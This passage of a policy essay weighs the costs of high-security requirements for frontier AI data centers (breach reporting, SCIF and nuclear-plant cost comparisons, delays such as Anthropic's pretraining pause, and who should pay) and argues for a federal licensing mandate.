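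The penalty for failing to report a breach has to exceed what a company would lose by reporting it. New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so even the higher penalty is less than 0.6 percent of any covered developer's yearly revenue. A company that expects to lose a major customer if it discloses a breach might well choose not to report it, unless it could also lose its license.

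### One incident, several reports

A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* reports that a federal council counted 52 existing or proposed reporting requirements in 2023. The staff who fill out these forms during an attack are often the same people who know how to stop it.

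The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that the drafters of the CIRCIA rule had paid "a lot of attention" to making it consistent with existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). Nobody outside government can check how well they succeeded until the final text is published.

New York and Illinois let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule that the state has designated. New York still requires a copy of each report at the same time. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting. CIRCIA would probably not qualify in either state, because it is meant to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks in general rather than to control catastrophic risks from AI.

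Congress could write a federal licensing law that meets both states' conditions. The operator would then make one call and file one written report, and the licensing agency would forward the relevant parts to CISA, the Defense Department and the states. The law should treat that call as meeting every other federal deadline for the same event. It should not penalize the operator if the agency forwards a report late.

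## What high security costs and who should pay

Reporting a breach costs an operator much less than preventing one. Prevention has five costs: construction, equipment, staff, lost computing performance, and time lost to slower research or a delayed launch. Operators are not invoiced for the last two, but these can be the largest.

There is no known public estimate of the full cost of an SL4 or SL5 facility, although RAND believes SL5 inference sites can be built with proven technology. A regulator would have to estimate the total from prices in other fields.

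### Prices from other fields

Building a SCIF costs between $350 and $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the price of an ordinary office building, $252 per square foot in its example, and adds a percentage for each security feature. For a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States without signal shielding, stronger construction adds 80 percent, or $202 per square foot, and security staff to oversee the work add another 90 percent, or $227. Shielding would raise the construction surcharge from 80 to 150 percent. The guidance expired in 2014 and its prices are out of date, but the proportions are still useful.

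Certification is cheap by comparison. In its 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated that an outside CMMC Level 2 assessment would cost a larger company about $118,000 over three years. For Level 3, it estimated about $21 million in initial engineering and $4 million a year afterward. GAO found in 2024 that agencies and cloud companies reported FedRAMP costs from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. None of these figures covers shielded racks, encryptors or bandwidth limiters for a frontier cluster, and we know of no public price list for that equipment.

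The best figures on security staffing costs come from nuclear plants. *Security Investments Workshop* (Perkins, 2019), a presentation from the industry's trade association, puts the average plant's security operating budget at about $14 million a year, of which 70 percent pays for security staff. Keeping one guard post filled costs around $360,000 a year, and cybersecurity adds about $1.3 million per plant. Security accounted for 4.3 percent of the total cost of generating nuclear power and 5.6 percent of operating costs. *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security* (Yadav, Prescott and colleagues, 2019), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, puts physical security at about 10 percent of operating and maintenance costs, so estimates can differ by nearly a factor of two even in an industry with well-kept accounts.

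Forecasts can be much further off. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected the reactor security rule it adopted in 2009 to cost the industry $116 million in one-time costs and $39 million a year. According to Perkins, the fleet's capital spending on security rose from $81 million in 2008 to $787 million in 2010, and totaled almost $2.2 billion from 2009 through 2012. Other orders may have caused some of that increase, but even a third of it would be several times the forecast. The forecast for operating costs was more accurate, since those costs were only $21 million higher in 2017 than in 2008 after adjusting for inflation. An AI regulator should therefore distrust early estimates of construction costs in particular.

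### A one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion per gigawatt from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion for a data center with Nvidia's newest chips.

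Owning and running such a site costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to a separate Epoch AI model that spreads the purchase price over the equipment's life. The table uses the same method, counting 13 percent of building costs and 24 percent of hardware costs each year.

| Cost | Low assumption | Per year | High assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1 million square feet at $350 | $46 million | 4 million square feet at $1,000 | $520 million |
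| Equipment | 0.5% added to the hardware bill | $36 million | 5% added | $360 million |
| Staff | One nuclear plant's security budget, adjusted for inflation | $20 million | Ten times as much | $200 million |
| Lost performance | 1% | $85 million | 13% | $1,105 million |
| Opening late | One month | $54 million | Six months | $325 million |
| Total | | $241 million | | $2,510 million |

Security adds about 3 percent to the site's yearly cost in the low case and 30 percent in the high case. Security construction and equipment equal 1.1 percent of the $44 billion purchase price in the low case and 12.5 percent in the high case.

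The floor areas, equipment shares and staffing multiple are assumptions. The construction figures are probably too high, because they count the full price of a SCIF as an extra cost even though the owner would have needed a building anyway. The two performance losses are within the range that tests of confidential computing have measured, but training across many servers could be much slower. *GPU Confidential Computing*, a blog post, puts the slowdown on the same hardware at 7 percent to 41 times, depending on the workload.

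The last row uses Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over its life. Scaled up to a gigawatt, that is at least $5 billion for a year's delay, or roughly $420 million a month.

In both cases, lost performance costs more than walls and guards combined. Each percentage point of lost performance wastes about $85 million a year in chips, power and buildings. The loss can be even greater for a developer that is short of computing power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that renting a gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year and that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn over $100 billion a year by selling answers from it. At that rate, a 1 percent slowdown would lose the developer $1 billion a year in sales, but only if customers would have bought the extra output.

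A regulator that wants to reduce the burden should start by reducing the performance loss, because giving operators six months to adapt their software could save more than removing half the guards.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

The table does not account for slower research. Two-person approvals, signed code and limits on outgoing data take up researchers' time, but there is no known published measurement of how much. If these controls lengthened a six-month development cycle by 5 percent, each new model would arrive about nine days later.

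Anthropic offers the best evidence of what a company will give up. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on new capabilities to projects that include alignment.

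A six-week delay would cost nearly $1 billion if it left a gigawatt of chips idle. But the chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime, so the main harm to the company is probably losing ground to competitors. Anthropic has not published how much of the delay was for security and how much for alignment. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between models, which outsiders can't check.

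Without a planned delay, developers may face an unplanned one. In September, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had followed OpenAI in pausing some training. Anthropic's pause came after two incidents and lasted several weeks. If the winter delay prevents another pause of that length, its net cost could be close to zero.

### Building security in or adding it later

Strategic Solutions Unlimited, a contractor, advises that fitting out an existing building is usually the cheapest way to get a SCIF. This is true of an empty office, but the owner of a working server hall also loses the use of the chips during construction.

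Shielding a hypothetical 100-megawatt, 400,000-square-foot hall during construction would cost about $71 million, based on the Army Corps' proportions and its 2012 base price. Adding the same shielding later might close the hall for three months, which would waste another $212 million in computing capacity. The later job would then cost about four times as much in total, even if the building work cost no more.

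Early shielding is wasted if the site never needs it. With these figures, the owner should install it at the start if the chance of needing it later is more than one in four. The same reasoning supports acting early on walls, cable routes and space for guards, which are expensive to change, but not buying early versions of equipment that staff can replace in an ordinary upgrade.

### Why companies spend too little by themselves

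The argument for requiring security by law starts with the fact that a developer bears only part of the harm when its model is stolen. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $18 billion, for example through cyberattacks that use the model. Suppose also that spending $200 million a year on protection would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent. The developer would save only $40 million a year on average, so refusing to buy the protection would be rational. Society as a whole, including the developer, would save an average of $400 million a year, twice what the protection costs.

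Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) similarly argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and "not a private business decision".

Companies have some private reasons to pay for security. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* gives a working estimate that cloud customers in regulated industries pay 20 to 30 percent more for confidential computing. Those customers are paying to protect their own data, and they have much less reason to pay a developer to keep its weights from a foreign intelligence agency.

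Competition makes the problem worse because a company that delays alone may lose customers. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that holding back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, "had real commercial consequences". A duty on every developer would remove that disadvantage among domestic rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes an opposing pressure, in which responsible practices attract recruits and other companies copy them to compete for staff. This probably works better for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk assessments, than for a secret limit on a management network. Amodei doesn't rely on this pressure alone and also proposes legislation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise urges governments to require model developers and the services that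 run their models to secure the systems they control. Support from two leading developers makes a mandate easier to pass, but they would also benefit from rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply with.

### Objections to a mandate

Small companies would pay more in proportion to their size. Under the Army Corps' model, part of the construction surcharge is 60 percent for SCIFs smaller than 5,000 square feet but 30 percent for those of 50,000 or more. Guards are an even larger fixed cost. A $20 million security staff adds about 0.2 percent to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site, but nearly 12 percent at a 20-megawatt site with the same running cost per megawatt. A license that applied only to frontier models would spare most small companies, but it would still burden a new developer trying to reach the frontier, and the country might lose a useful competitor.

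Developers may also look overseas for capacity they can't get at home, and Brookings is studying the security risks of building frontier data centers there. Judging by the Carnegie Endowment's model, speed would influence such moves more than taxes or energy prices. A license that added 12 months of waiting would therefore do more to push projects overseas than one that required more guards. If a developer's duties apply wherever its model weights are held, it couldn't escape the security standard by moving a cluster abroad. But the standard couldn't bind a foreign developer with no business in the United States.

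The hardest objection to high security is that the lead it protects may disappear anyway. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay for security work uses up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. Assuming a theft would erase the whole lead, the work must lower the chance of theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points to preserve more of the lead than the delay uses up. That is a lot to expect from six weeks of work on one model. If the improvements also protected the next three models, the required reduction would fall to 3 to 6 points for each model, which is much more plausible.

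This calculation treats the lead over China as the only thing worth protecting. Criminals and other states might also use a stolen model, and sabotage could damage services that people depend on. These risks would remain even if a rival country caught up. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid long delays, though it does little to justify poor security for the weights.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Defense Department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits when it writes rules for its contractors. A licensing law could require the same comparison, provided that the licensing agency publishes its assumptions.

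### Who should pay

| Payer | Suitable costs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Walls, guards, equipment and inspections | Heaviest for small companies |
| Customers, through higher prices | The same, where competition allows | They may switch to an unlicensed foreign service |
| Several developers sharing a site | Halls and guards for smaller companies | One break-in could expose them all |
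| Taxpayers, through tax credits | Features beyond what the license requires | Some companies would have paid anyway |
| Government, through services | Intelligence, vetting, research and military defense | Taxpayers support profitable companies |

Regulators can let electric utilities charge security costs to customers who have few alternatives. In September 2001, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission promised to let utilities recover prudent security spending through electricity rates. Since 2023, it has also let them earn a return on some cybersecurity investments that go beyond the mandatory standards. An AI developer, by contrast, has no regulated price, so its ability to pass on security costs depends on whether its competitors face the same costs.

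Many nuclear plants are in a similar position because they sell power in competitive markets. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 63 of 79 plants lost money in 2016, and warn that high security costs are very hard to sustain in those conditions. Owners who can't pass on a cost have a strong reason to press for weaker rules. Nearly all the savings from the security changes the NRC proposed in June 2026 would go to industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) says the rule's clear objective is to save owners money. The NRC says the changes would preserve adequate protection.

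Nuclear plants also show that the government's share of security costs can be hard to measure. An opinion piece from CleanTechnica (2021) estimates that security costs about $50 million a year per reactor, including police, national agencies and the fuel supply chain, and that the operator pays half or less. Perkins's figures imply that operators pay only about $12 million per reactor. Government clearly carries some of the burden, though, because the law does not require plants to defend against enemy states.

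AI operators should pay for everything a license requires inside the fence. They control those costs, and the largest can afford them if SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate is even roughly right. A 25 percent tax credit on the high case's $5.5 billion of construction and equipment would give one company about $1.4 billion for complying with the law. Credits make more sense when other buyers will share the benefits, as with the first accelerator that protects its memory from the host.

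Smaller developers need a different kind of help. Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* describes Nooks, a company that rents accredited SCIF space to several clients by subscription. A licensed AI hall could work similarly, with developers sharing guards and walls but keeping separate servers, networks and keys. The government might guarantee the first few years' rent, because a provider would otherwise have to build the hall before knowing whether enough small developers would use it.

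The state should pay for what only it can provide, including threat intelligence, federal record checks and defense against military attack. IAPS also wants public funding for research on neglected problems, such as how to stop AI chips from leaking secrets through electromagnetic signals. A company that funded this research itself would capture only part of the benefit.

Faster approval could be the cheapest form of support. If a month's delay costs a one-gigawatt site about $420 million, issuing a permit a month sooner would save more than the $350 million that hardened construction costs in the low case. The government could offer priority review to operators that submit a complete security design before construction starts, but it would need enough qualified reviewers to do so.
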